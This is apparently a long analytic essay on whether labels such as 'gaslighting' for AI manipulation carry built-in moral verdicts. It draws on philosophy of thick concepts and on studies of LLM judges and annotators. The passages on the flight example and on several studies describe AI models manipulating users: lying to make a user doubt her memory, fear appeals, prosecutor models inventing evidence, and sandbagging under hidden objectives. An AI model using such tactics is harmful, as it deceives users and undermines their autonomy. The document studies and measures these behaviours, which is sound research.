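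A developer might argue that frequent false corrections make users distrust themselves whether the assistant is lying or mistaken. That is a good reason to count versions B and C together, but a weaker reason to call them both "gaslighting" rather than "false corrections", because "gaslighting" is also an accusation.

A word's traditional meaning can favor one side as much as a new definition can. CNRS points out that Stevenson calls only the second speaker's definition persuasive, although the first speaker uses the traditional definition of "culture" to exclude the friend. Likewise, a company that defines gaslighting as requiring a malicious purpose has chosen a definition that clears most of what its assistant does.

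### Foot's "rude" and the parallel with "lewd"

In *Moral Arguments*, the moral philosopher Philippa Foot (1958) denied that a separate moral premise is always necessary. She was attacking the view that disputes about whether an ethical concept applies can always break down because there is no objective way to settle them. Her example was "rude". The word expresses disapproval, but she thought people can correctly apply it only to behaviour that causes offence by indicating lack of respect. If someone accepts that a remark caused this kind of offence but denies that it was rude, Foot writes, "we shall stare, and ask him what sort of behavior is rude" (quoted in Eklund 2011, *What are Thick Concepts?*).

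The same reasoning applied to version C gives:

1. The assistant lied about what the user had said, to make her distrust her memory.
2. So it gaslit her.
3. So what it did was bad in a certain way.

If Foot's approach works here, anyone who accepts line 1 must also accept line 3 because of what "gaslit" means, so the reviewer wouldn't need to defend a moral premise.

R. M. Hare replied in 1963 that an argument of the same form, with a slur in place of Foot's "rude", would justify contempt for an ethnic group. Later philosophers often replace the slur with "lewd", which avoids the question of whether slurs and thick terms work alike. Their version goes from the premise that something is an overt sexual display to the claim that it is lewd, and from there to the conclusion that it is bad in a certain way. If both steps followed from the meanings of words, nobody could consistently accept the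 premise and see nothing bad in the display, but plenty of people do. At most, they have to agree that the display is lewd in some neutral sense, and "rude" should then work the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this reply refutes Foot. A person who agrees that the bowl contains dried plums may refuse to say "prunes", but it still contains prunes. Foot allowed that someone might reject the whole practice of calling things polite or rude, and said that arguments with him about rudeness would never begin. Eklund uses this concession against her, arguing that if the description entails that the behaviour is bad, it is bad whether or not he agrees to use the word.

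He also asks whether Foot's "causes offence" means actual or justifiable offence. If it means actual offence, the definition seems to cover the wrong cases, since a touchy colleague can be offended by a civil email. If it means justifiable offence, the definition is no longer purely descriptive. Anyone defining gaslighting faces a similar choice. "Makes the user doubt her memory" includes version A, while "makes her doubt it without good reason" requires an annotator to evaluate the user's reasons.

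Eklund grants that Foot's argument has some intuitive appeal. When a description fits a word perfectly, the word seems to follow automatically. This probably explains why the step from the lie in version C to "bad" feels so easy. Almost everyone already accepts the moral premise, so they don't notice that they have used it.

People notice the missing premise when they don't share the evaluation. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example of othering, a model emphasizes differences between groups, such as their customs or beliefs, so that readers start to think in terms of "us" and "them". A chatbot that helps a football club write to its supporters might do this in every paragraph and include rude remarks about a rival team. Many readers would accept the description and see no harm in it. A developer who wants to hold it against the chatbot has to explain what is wrong with it, because calling it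 "othering" doesn't explain that.

### Why gaslighting ranks high in risk of harm

El-Sayed and colleagues give a reason for their view of gaslighting, which they use to illustrate a high risk of harm. With its unstated steps filled in, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A model that gaslights a user destabilises her sense of reality.
2. Destabilising someone's sense of reality reduces her autonomy.
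3. A process that reduces someone's autonomy carries inherent process harm.
4. So gaslighting carries inherent process harm.
5. Someone with less autonomy is more likely to make a poorly informed decision, which is more likely to lead to outcome harm.
6. So gaslighting also makes outcome harm more likely.
7. Developers should give priority to techniques that carry process harm and make outcome harm more likely.
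8. So developers should give priority to gaslighting.

This argument doesn't assume that gaslighting is wrong. A person can accept line 1 without holding any moral view, and psychologists could in principle test lines 2 and 5. Most of the moral content is in line 3. Like the non-circular version of the flight argument, this one supports its conclusion with a description and a separate moral premise.

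Line 3 has two readings. El-Sayed and colleagues describe the process harm of manipulation as harm to autonomy or cognitive integrity. If "process harm" just means a loss of autonomy caused by how someone exerts influence, line 3 is true by definition, and line 4 adds no criticism to line 2. If it means that this loss counts morally against the process, line 3 is a moral claim, which they support elsewhere in the paper by citing the common view that manipulation fails to respect autonomy. A reader who sees only the ranking could easily equivocate on "harm" by accepting line 3 as a definition and then treating line 4 as a moral finding.

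Line 2 is easier to attack. The definition they quote elsewhere contains the words "dysfunctional" and "attempts", and the ranking uses neither. Without "dysfunctional", nothing excludes a therapist who helps a patient question the voices he hears, even though she probably leaves him with more autonomy. Counting only cases in which autonomy falls would exclude her, but it would also make line 2 trivial. A developer would then have to show that a reply had reduced the user's autonomy before calling it gaslighting, so the argument would be circular about autonomy, though still not about wrongness.

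The missing word "attempts" matters for version C. Suppose the user looks at her booking, sees the 9th, and stops trusting the assistant. The assistant attempted to make her doubt herself, but her sense of reality is intact and she has lost no autonomy. A ranking by risk can include failed attempts if attempts of that kind succeed often enough, but whether they do has to be settled by evidence.

El-Sayed and colleagues contrast gaslighting with personalisation, which they rank lowest. They point out that tailoring a rational argument to someone's interests, such as telling a traveller in a hurry that the train is fast, doesn't reduce her autonomy. They add that personalisation can lead to some process harm by making harmful techniques more effective. One could say much the same about challenging a person's sense of reality, since whether it is harmful depends on whether it is done with lies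 or accurate evidence. But "personalisation" covers good and bad cases, whereas "gaslighting" names only the bad ones. The gap in the ranking therefore depends partly on how ordinary words happen to group the cases.

The published ranking also covers only the six broad mechanisms. Gaslighting takes its rank from its category, "manipulative strategies", which ranks second, after deception. A statement about what most other people do has the same rank because it is on the same sub-list, although nothing in the eight lines applies to it.

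One of their five reasons for concentrating on process harms is that there is "widespread consensus against process harms associated with manipulation", which they consider less contestable than some outcome harms. This is a sensible reason to start with process harms, but it is weaker support for line 3, because people can agree that gaslighting is bad and still disagree about which replies are gaslighting. If some of them treat badness as part of what the word means, their agreement was guaranteed and is no evidence about version B. The paper also notes that views of acceptable persuasion change over time and differ between contexts and individuals. Agreement about cases described without the label would be better evidence.

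They call the ranking "not an exact science" and say they want it to be transparent "to invite contestation". A critic can accept that invitation by disputing lines 2 and 5 with evidence and line 3 with moral argument. If they had defined gaslighting as wrongful, the critic could have disputed little except the verdict itself. They also say they use the ranking solely to decide which mitigations to develop first. Their argument gives some support to that decision, but it doesn't establish that any particular reply marked as gaslighting wronged a user.

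### The comparison with murder and theft

Murder is often described as wrongful killing. On that definition, "it was murder, so it was wrong" is as circular as the same argument about gaslighting, yet nobody proposes to give up the word. A defender of the taxonomies can say that everyone accepts that murder is wrong, so people argue about whether a particular killing was murder. That question divides into smaller ones, such as whether the killer meant to kill and whether he was defending himself. Similarly, reviewers of the flight conversation could ask whether the assistant had the right date and what it was trying to achieve, instead of debating the ethics of gaslighting.

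This is often good advice, but the word "murder" contributes less to it than it seems to. Eklund observes that it seems no easier to argue from purely descriptive premises to "this was murder" than to "this was a wrongful killing". The smaller questions help when people already agree on which excuses count. Suppose a doctor ends a dying patient's life at the patient's request. Someone who says that this is murder, and therefore wrong, will not persuade anyone who thinks such a killing permissible, because arguing about whether it is murder is still arguing about whether it is wrong.

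Courts can resolve such disputes for legal purposes because they have a procedure. English law, for example, defines theft as dishonestly appropriating someone else's property, intending to deprive them of it permanently. "Dishonestly" is evaluative, like "unfairly" in the definition of scapegoating, but a jury applies it by the standards of ordinary decent people after hearing both sides, and the prosecution has to prove its case. An appeal court can correct a judge who explains the test wrongly.

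After a conviction, "it was theft, so he is liable to punishment" isn't circular, because a statute attaches the penalty to theft. But the conviction doesn't prove that the thief acted wrongly all things considered, since he may have been stealing bread for his children.

In version B of the flight example, the assistant insisted on the 12th without checking the log. Asking whether such carelessness is enough for gaslighting is like asking whether recklessness is enough for a particular crime. Legislators and higher courts settle the legal question for everyone in the jurisdiction, but the taxonomies have no comparable authority behind them. Two teams who test the same model can therefore disagree about whether it gaslighted the user, and further study of the log won't show which team is right.

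A developer can imitate part of the legal arrangement by publishing a rule and appointing someone to decide the hard cases. "This reply breaks our rule, so our filter blocks it" would then be a good argument, but its conclusion would be about the company's rule. Concluding that the reply was morally wrong would still require a moral premise. A majority vote or an LLM judge also determines which label a reply gets, but that alone gives no reason to think the moral question has been answered correctly.

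### Is it name-calling to call a reply gaslighting?

A company accused of gaslighting might reply that the accusation is itself name-calling. El-Sayed and colleagues have no entry for name-calling, but the propaganda lists do. The 2019 definition by Da San Martino and colleagues covers labelling the target of a campaign as something the audience fears, hates or finds undesirable, and most audiences dislike gaslighting. A rival's advertisement calling the assistant a gaslighter would qualify. A research paper reporting a rate of gaslighting probably wouldn't, unless the researchers were campaigning against the company. The definition of loaded language is easier to meet, since "gaslighting" has strong emotional implications and people often use it to influence others.

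That doesn't make the accusation false. The 2019 definition of name-calling doesn't mention truth, so an accurate label can count as name-calling. If the assistant lied as it does in version C, "the assistant gaslights its users" in an advertisement might be both name-calling and a fair description of what happened.

The company's argument, "that's name-calling, so it's wrong", needs a moral premise, just as the researcher's did. If the premise is that name-calling is always pro tanto wrong, then a charity does something pro tanto wrong when it campaigns against a trafficker and calls him one, which is hard to believe. If the premise is that only unfair name-calling is wrong, someone has to decide whether "gaslighting" was a fair description, so the company has to return to discussing what its assistant did.

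People who compile a list don't contradict themselves by using labels that meet their own definition of name-calling, unless they claim that all name-calling is wrong. But a developer who turned the definition into a training penalty might discourage a chatbot from telling a user that her partner is gaslighting her, even when he is.

Bentham was in a similar position, since he objected to condemning names yet gave his own fallacies names such as "the snail's-pace argument" and "false consolation". The latter means answering a complaint about an abuse by pointing out how much worse off people are in other countries. He wrote that the name he had given this argument showed how bad it was better than almost anything else could. But he also gave a reason, which was that nobody would accept the argument in his own case. As an example, he imagined a landlord whose tenant offered him a remark about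 the nation's general wealth instead of half a year's rent. A reader who thinks the name is unfair can ignore it and judge the argument by this example.

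## What do annotators and automated judges do when they apply the labels?

A reviewer who has a definition may still label a reply based on her general opinion of it. If she dislikes the reply, she may tick "gaslighting" before checking what the assistant knew. When the definition mentions only what the assistant said and why, her opinion shouldn't change her answer, and researchers can test whether it does.

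### How to tell whether a verdict affects a label

One way to test whether annotators' politics affect their labels is to show them the same technique used for opposite causes. The policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied would suit this test, because the model argued for a policy with some participants and against it with others. One of the British policies was to end tax breaks for private schools. Suppose the model warns one user that ending the tax breaks will close schools and force children to move just before their exams, and warns another that state schools will crumble if the tax breaks stay. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as stimulating excessive negative emotions by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. If annotators who support ending the tax breaks mostly label the first warning an appeal to fear, and those who oppose ending them mostly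 label the second, their politics are probably affecting the labels.

Even so, the annotators might be following the definition. Supporters of the policy may believe that few schools will close, so the first warning looks exaggerated to them. They would then be disagreeing with their opponents about a forecast. To rule this out, the researchers could give all the annotators the same figures for likely closures, or use a definition that doesn't depend on a forecast, such as whether the reply mentions harm to children.

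In another test, two groups answer different questions about the same items. One group says whether an item has certain features, and the other says whether it breaks a rule against those features. If the second group only looks for the features, the two sets of answers should match.

### Judging features and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) ran this second test in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a simple rule for each of four settings, and any one of three features was enough to break it.

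| Setting | Features that break the rule | Fewer violations found when people judged the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
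| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 online workers labelled each item under each condition. In the factual condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker said yes to any feature. In the rule condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. No worker took part in both conditions for the same setting.

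In all four settings, people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. With a gap of 15 points, if 12 out of 20 people described a dog in a way that broke the rule, only nine of another 20 would say the dog broke the rule. The gap was widest for borderline items. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of all meals, but for 63.3% of meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labels conflicted with the rest. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of all comments.

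The scoring may explain part of the result, because someone in the factual condition had three chances to produce a violation and one careless "yes" was enough, while someone in the rule condition answered a single question. It can't explain why people in the rule condition also reported the features themselves less often, for 11 of the 12 features, although some of them may have left features unticked to be consistent with their verdict.

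Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. One was that people who see a dress code know the clothes are for an office and may judge "high skin exposure" by that standard. So they ran a third condition, which asked about the features and mentioned the purpose (for example, whether the clothes were suitable for an office or school) but not the rule. The labels from this condition still differed significantly from those in the rule condition in all four settings. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about violating the rule or complying with it, or whether people gave their verdict before or after identifying the features.

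They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict may harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. This is plausible, but it fits some of the results better than others. The gaps were largest for meals and dogs, where the judgement doesn't directly accuse a person, and smaller for clothes and comments, where it more obviously does. Perhaps participants were thinking of the cook and the dog's owner. The gaps may also differ because it is harder to say how much fried food is "a significant amount" than to recognise an obscenity.

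Balagopalan and colleagues trained some automatic classifiers on the factual labels and others on the rule labels, then tested both against people's judgements of the rule. The classifiers trained on factual labels wrongly flagged more items in every setting. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

### Would the same thing happen with "gaslighting"?

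A developer who trains a filter on descriptive labels and then blocks everything it flags may run into the same problem. Suppose annotators mark every reply that contradicts a user's account of what she said. If the same people had judged whether each reply broke a rule against contradicting users, they might well have decided that some did not. That wouldn't prove the filter is wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues do not settle whether it is better to establish the facts and then apply the rule, or to reach a verdict and then give reasons for it.

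However, breaking a rule and doing wrong are different. A participant can see that a skirt is too short for the dress code and still think the code is ridiculous. The experiment therefore shows that people answer differently when they judge a violation, but not how they answer when they morally condemn something.

The researchers also chose features that don't depend on anyone's state of mind, whereas several definitions of gaslighting require the speaker to have an aim. In the flight example, an annotator has to guess whether the assistant was mistaken about the date or lying. If people give the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, they have more reason to do so here than with a photograph of a plate of chips. The gap could therefore be larger for gaslighting than for the forum comments, even though, of the four settings, the comments are the most like a chatbot's replies.

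Another possibility is that the word "gaslighting" has the same effect as the rule, because people know it is an accusation without reading a policy. In that case, annotators would apply the word less readily than a description of the same conduct, such as "told the user a known falsehood about what she said, to make her distrust her memory". Or they might be less generous to a chatbot than to a person and apply the word as readily as the description. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same replies and the same definition, with the word "gaslighting" above the definition for only one group.

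Older research on juries suggests a more direct way for verdicts to affect labels. Balagopalan and colleagues describe experiments by Holyoak and colleagues in which people first saw the evidence as mixed, then as more one-sided as they moved towards a verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues don't think this explains their own results, because their participants judged simple items quickly and different people answered the two questions. But reading a long chat transcript is more like hearing a trial, so a reviewer who decides early that an assistant is a bully may read its next ambiguous correction as deliberate.

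The order of questions for MentalManip's film dialogues might encourage this. Annotators decided whether somebody in a dialogue was manipulating somebody before they considered the technique, such as whether a man's explanation for coming home late was a rationalization. Their choice of technique therefore isn't independent evidence that the dialogue contains manipulation.

### How well does an automated judge agree with people?

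To check the LLM judge that looked for manipulative cues in Gemini's replies, Akbulut and colleagues collected 499 model replies from 271 conversations. Some conversations were simulated, and others came from earlier versions of their human studies. Crowd-workers supplied 5,401 annotations, and experts and the researchers added more. Each annotation covered one cue, so although a reply received about 11 crowd annotations on average, each combination of reply and cue received fewer than one and a half. Balagopalan and colleagues had 20 people label each item, which makes it much easier to tell whether people disagree about an item or one person misread it.

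The judge agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear cases. For each cue, two to five university professors who study manipulation or related subjects labelled clear positive and negative examples. The experts found the cue in 92.8% of the examples the judge flagged (its precision), and the judge flagged 93.8% of the examples in which the experts found the cue (its recall).

The cues were more common in the set behind these figures than they are in real conversations. If all three figures describe the same pooled count, about 39% of the examples contained the cue in question, and the judge wrongly flagged between 4% and 5% of the others. If a cue appeared in only 5% of replies and the judge made errors at the same rates, nearly half of its flags would be wrong. The judge probably does better in practice, because most ordinary replies contain nothing that resembles a cue. In the control condition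 of a set of simulated conversations, it flagged only 1.9% of replies for any of the eight cues, so it wrongly flagged at most 1.9%.

Akbulut and colleagues also built a harder test. For each cue, they took up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label them using written definitions and examples. The updated judge agreed with the human labels only 57.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

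This is a poor result, but it understates the judge's accuracy on ordinary text, since the researchers deliberately left out obvious negatives. The set also contains only replies that the earlier judge flagged, so it excludes any manipulation that the earlier judge missed.

Both accuracy figures combine all eight cues, so they would not show whether the judge recognises false promises almost perfectly but does badly with attempts to make users doubt their own perception. This limits comparisons between cues. Akbulut and colleagues report that appeals to fear were among the most frequent cues, but part of the reason could be that the judge detects them more readily than attempts to create doubt.

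### Why do people disagree about the cues?

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how far experts agreed with the judge and with laypeople, using alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. The experts' alpha was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. These low figures presumably reflect the harder examples, because the judge and the experts rarely differed on the clear ones.

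Annotators can agree on most replies and still have an alpha near zero. Suppose two annotators each label 95 out of 100 replies as appeals to fear, but leave out a different five. They agree on 90 replies, yet their alpha is about −0.05, because two people who say yes that often would agree on about 90 by chance. Labels may be this lopsided when researchers select replies that a judge has already flagged. The alpha still shows that one annotator's exceptions don't help predict the other's.

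The low agreement between experts and laypeople matters for how the public understands the results. A developer will want a judge that agrees with experts, but most people who read a newspaper report about a manipulative chatbot are laypeople, and they may imagine different replies from the ones experts would call manipulative.

Moral disagreement is only one possible cause of differences between annotators. In the propaganda datasets, annotators mark passages within an article, so two people can recognise the same insult and disagree about where it begins. Here people labelled whole replies, so that problem can't arise, and vague definitions are a more likely cause. Akbulut and colleagues define "doubt in user's perception" as questioning someone's perspective, capabilities and recollection of events, and add that this includes gaslighting. In version A of the flight example, the user did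 say the 12th, and the assistant correctly tells her that she may be misremembering. The assistant is questioning her recollection, so an annotator who follows the wording will apply the label. An annotator who takes the reference to gaslighting as a guide won't, even if the two agree about every fact and moral question in the case.

Other definitions require a judgement of degree. An appeal to fear has to stimulate "excessive" emotion, so annotators must decide how much people should fear, say, facial recognition cameras. "Othering and maligning" includes scapegoating, which requires unfair blame. Akbulut and colleagues explain that blame is unfair when someone assigns it without sufficient justification and plays down other causes. This helps annotators more than "unfairly" alone because it directs them to the evidence, but they can still disagree about how much justification is sufficient.

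The agreement figures can't show which of these reasons applies, because annotators don't record why they left a box blank. Balagopalan and colleagues asked people to tick the features behind their verdicts, and a study of manipulation could do the same. If annotators who reject "appeal to fear" mostly say the danger was real, they disagree about the facts. If they say the fear was justified because the cause was good, their opinion of the cause has affected the label.

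### "I urge you to update your belief"

A judge's label is sometimes surprising. Wei and colleagues report that their courtroom models used more coercive language after training, and they give "I urge you to update your belief" as an example, presumably of belief coercion.

That label's definition mentions a specific probability or the decision the listener ought to reach, and the quoted words contain neither. They also don't dictate anything, since a person who is urged to do something is free to refuse. If the prosecutor had added "to 95%", the sentence would fit the definition, but it would still be strange to call it coercive, because the juror loses nothing by ignoring it.

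The phrase "update your belief" makes more sense in the context of the prompt, which describes a listener who starts with a prior belief and updates it by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The prosecutor's assigned task is to influence that belief. The phrase therefore uses the prompt's own vocabulary for the result the model was instructed to seek.

There is a better reason to object to the behaviour than the one its name suggests. The juror was also a language model, and language models tend to follow instructions, so a sentence telling it what to believe might raise its estimate of guilt without giving it any evidence. Wei and colleagues found that belief coercion was among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final estimate, after they allowed for differences between cases and prompts. But logical appeals were associated with higher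 estimates too, so this doesn't show that the juror was obeying an order. "Asserting the conclusion" would describe the tactic more accurately than "coercion", and one could then ask whether it is objectionable when the listener is a person.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the judge found in a trial. With a sceptical juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, a prosecutor could gain at most 0.9 by persuasion. Telling the juror what to decide counted as a misaligned strategy, so it reduced the reward by a third of that maximum, as much as a threat did. The penalty more than halved the number of misaligned strategies per trial in models that had no preliminary training on good examples, and most of the reduction was in coercive strategies. Some of this reduction may have come from prosecutors no longer asking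 explicitly for a conviction.

### Judging from one side of the case

Wei and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise invented evidence, and the results depended on the role a model was playing when it answered. They collected false claims that models had made as prosecutors, 100 from each of three stages of training, and asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. One case was the trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804, during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. A model acting as prosecutor had claimed that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night, but the evidence did not support this.

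In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial up to just before the false claim, and then the court interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. Models accepted more false claims when they answered as prosecutors. As their training in persuasion went on, they also became worse at spotting the same false claims.

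This loosely resembles the partisan annotator who fails to see exaggeration in a warning she agrees with. But the replayed trial also gave the model more text to read, including its own earlier arguments, and that alone might have confused it. Wei and colleagues suggest that the role puts the model under pressure. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who wants a model to check its own replies for manipulation should probably ask it in a fresh conversation.

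## Can neutral descriptions or two-step schemes replace condemning labels?

If the word "gaslighting" condemns the behaviour it names, a developer could describe the behaviour instead. Google DeepMind's researchers partly made this change between their 2024 list and their 2026 experiments.

### From "gaslighting" to "doubt in user's perception"

Akbulut and colleagues drew their eight manipulative cues from the 2024 list by El-Sayed and colleagues but changed most of the names. The table matches each older entry with its closest counterpart.

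| 2024 entry | 2026 cue | Condemning words in the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting | Doubt in user's perception | "gaslighting" |
| Stimulation of negative emotions | Appeal to fear; appeals to guilt | "excessive", "fearmongering" (fear only) |
| Alienation or othering; scapegoating | Othering and maligning | "scapegoating", "unfairly" |
| Unsubstantiated guarantees | False promises | None beyond the name |
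| Social conformity pressure | Social conformity pressure | None |
| Threats | No counterpart | |
| No counterpart | Doubt in environment | None |
| No counterpart | False urgency or scarcity | None beyond the name |

"Gaslighting" and "scapegoating" no longer appear as names, but the new names aren't all milder. To malign someone is to speak ill of them, usually unfairly, and "false promises" sounds worse than "unsubstantiated guarantees". The researchers say they chose these eight cues because outside experts considered them the most vital for tracking threats to people's autonomy when they deliberate, but they don't explain why they changed the names.

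The condemning words mostly remain in the definitions, which annotators will read. People who see only the published chart will see the milder names, though the chart as a whole is still about manipulative cues. The milder names therefore help readers, who are less likely to take each bar as a separate accusation, more than they help annotators, whose own verdicts might affect the count.

### What the cues did to people's opinions

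The 2026 experiments also tested whether the cues go with changes of mind. In the policy studies, participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100, then either talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with one-sided arguments. They rated the proposal again and could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. (The researchers had invented the groups, and told participants so afterwards.)

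As reported earlier, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a cue when it had instructions to use them, against 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The published counts give these rates for the outcomes the model or the cards were arguing for:

| Outcome in the policy studies | Told to use cues | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion grew much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Opinion changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
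| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up some of the bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both kinds of conversation did significantly better than the cards on the first three outcomes. They did not differ significantly from each other on any of the four outcomes, although one kind contained more than three times as many replies with cues.

The instructions to manipulate made more difference in conversations about investments and health supplements than in those about policy. On investments, 49% of participants strengthened their original preference when the model had been told to use cues, against 42% when it hadn't. On health supplements, 55% changed sides, against 41%. But the LLM judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell from these results whether the cues themselves persuaded anyone.

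Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations that contained a given cue with those that didn't. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it had used othering and maligning, or had cast doubt on their sources of information. The researchers left out rarer cues. They also didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of these associations may be due to chance. The direction of cause is unclear too. A model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting its position.

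None of these figures measures wrongness. An assistant that invents a danger to get a signature has treated the user badly even if appeals to fear put people off. An assistant that supplies accurate cost figures has done nothing wrong if a participant reads them and turns against a railway. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for a similar reason, since honest arguments can change minds too. A count of cues comes closer, but only for someone who already accepts that the cues are wrong.

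### What a neutral description lets in

A neutral name usually covers more than the condemning word it replaces. Suppose a user sends an assistant a photograph of mushrooms she has picked, and they are death caps. The assistant should say "Don't eat those, they can destroy your liver", which is an appeal to fear. The correct reply in version A of the flight example is a similar case.

The cue "doubt in environment" raises the same problem. It covers cultivating uncertainty about information from other people or from institutions such as the news media. Akbulut and colleagues simulated some conversations in which they asked the assistant only to help with a decision, and others in which it had a side to argue. Cues were rare in the first kind, but this one was more prominent there than in the second. A helpful assistant should tell the user when a newspaper story is unreliable.

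The list's compilers can exclude such cases by adding conditions. For example, their requirement that an appeal to fear exaggerate or invent a danger rules out the true warning about mushrooms.

The compilers could count doubt in the user's perception only when the log supports the user's account. This would exclude version A but still include version B, where the assistant is honestly mistaken. To exclude B, they would have to add a condition about the assistant's purpose. Each addition brings the description closer to the ordinary meaning of "gaslighting" but makes it harder to check.

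Even a long description may include the wrong cases. Friends planning a surprise party might lie to the guest of honour about what she said, so that she distrusts her memory of agreeing to dinner on Saturday. This fits the narrow definition of gaslighting discussed earlier, but few people would seriously call the friends gaslighters.

### McDowell's argument

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that this kind of repair may never succeed. He was criticising the view that a thick concept consists of a neutral description plus an attitude towards whatever fits it. On that view, an outsider could learn the description and use it to predict how people would apply the word to new cases, without understanding the attitude. McDowell saw no reason to assume that this is possible. The things people call cruel may have nothing in common, described neutrally, that sets them apart from everything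 else. Philosophers call this claim shapelessness, because evaluative categories are supposed to have no shape at the descriptive level. If so, the outsider would have to understand what people see as bad about cruel things, as Williams also suggested.

"Gaslighting" may be a label that neutral descriptions can't replace. A husband can gaslight his wife by hiding her brooch, lying about a conversation, or raising an eyebrow in front of her friends. Someone who doesn't already understand the term might study a hundred such cases and still not know whether it applies to planning a surprise party, which also involves hiding things and lying.

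Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, so they must have picked up some pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. McDowell's defenders can answer that this pattern is evaluative. A language model trained on many uses of "gaslighting" complicates the dispute a little, because it may apply the word to new cases much as people do. Even if it does, a developer still wouldn't have a neutral definition to publish, because nobody could say exactly what pattern the model had learned.

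Simon Blackburn replied that shapelessness, even if real, doesn't show that evaluation is part of what a word describes. The things people find funny may have no neutral feature in common either, because human amusement is complicated. Elstein and Hurka's analyses avoid the problem differently. In them, the evaluation helps determine which properties count, so they don't need a neutral description that applies to exactly the same things as the word.

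A developer can avoid much of this dispute, because a category in a taxonomy doesn't have to cover exactly what an English word covers. "False statements about what the user said earlier" includes honest mistakes and misses gaslighting done with a raised eyebrow. Such statements may still be worth counting, as long as nobody reports the total as a rate of gaslighting. McDowell's argument matters more when the developer trains a model to avoid whatever the description covers. If he is right, any fixed description will miss some ways of gaslighting people, and training could push the model towards those.

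### CogManip's operational rules

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 15 manipulation strategies twice, first with a definition and then with an "operational rule" meant to help a judge detect the strategy. The study tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension product or talking about loneliness. Each model had a hidden objective and wrote private reasoning before each of four replies to a simulated user. An LLM judge read the reasoning and the replies and scored each strategy from 0 to 10.

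Many of the rules still contain evaluative words. For example, perspectival subversion means "sophistically" blaming the user's sensitivity for problems that lie elsewhere, and emotional blackmail involves "exploiting" her guilt or sense of responsibility. A judge applying these rules has to decide whether the blame is misplaced and whether the appeal is exploitative.

The rule for false urgency relies more on wording. The definition refers to "groundless panic", but the rule drops "groundless" and gives sample phrases such as "must act immediately", adding that this pressure deprives the user of time to reflect and check other sources. An assistant does all of this when it tells someone to leave the house at once because her carbon monoxide alarm is sounding. Adding "when there is no such danger" would fix the problem, so McDowell's argument isn't needed to explain it.

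The rule for fact denial covers bluntly denying what the user says she remembers, for instance by implying that she misremembered, and so making her doubt herself. All three versions of the flight conversation come close to this, including the one in which the assistant is right. Yet the judge found no fact denial in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages such open denial. Fact denial may also be absent because the scenarios are mostly about decisions the user has yet to make, so she and the assistant have little reason to argue about past events.

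The judge's instructions also encourage high counts. Under them, even one extra empathetic sentence can be manipulation if the assistant planned it in its private reasoning, and the judge should not give zero lightly. But the assistant is instructed to write down how it will achieve its hidden objective, so nearly every reply comes with a plan. A kind remark to a lonely user can therefore add to the manipulation score whether or not it helps her.

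A further experiment suggests that some of the points are weak evidence of manipulation. Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for creating dependency and for emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point. Its scores rose for obfuscation, perspectival subversion, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging (hiding a preferred conclusion behind a show of neutrality). The researchers say these increases may reflect cautious phrasing "rather than clearly harmful manipulation".

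The wording of the rules makes this explanation plausible. One sign of obfuscation is failing to give a clear choice between two options for two or more turns, but an assistant that respects a user's autonomy may well leave the choice to her. The rule also requires the assistant to be deliberately downplaying the consequences by doing so, but a judge told to find as many strategies as possible could easily overlook that. Strategic sandbagging was also the only strategy whose score, across all the models, tended to rise with the simulated user's resistance to influence. If a high score can reflect mere caution, someone must decide separately which of the scored replies are objectionable.

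### Identifying first and evaluating second

PUPPET, the taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong. The first stage is to decide whether something is manipulation, based on how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities, and how far the system tailors it to the individual. A case need not have all three features. The second stage is to decide whether the manipulation is "wrong or right". This depends on whether it benefits the user or serves a competing interest, and also on how vulnerable the user is, whether she can reverse what she is steered into doing, and how much power the other side has.

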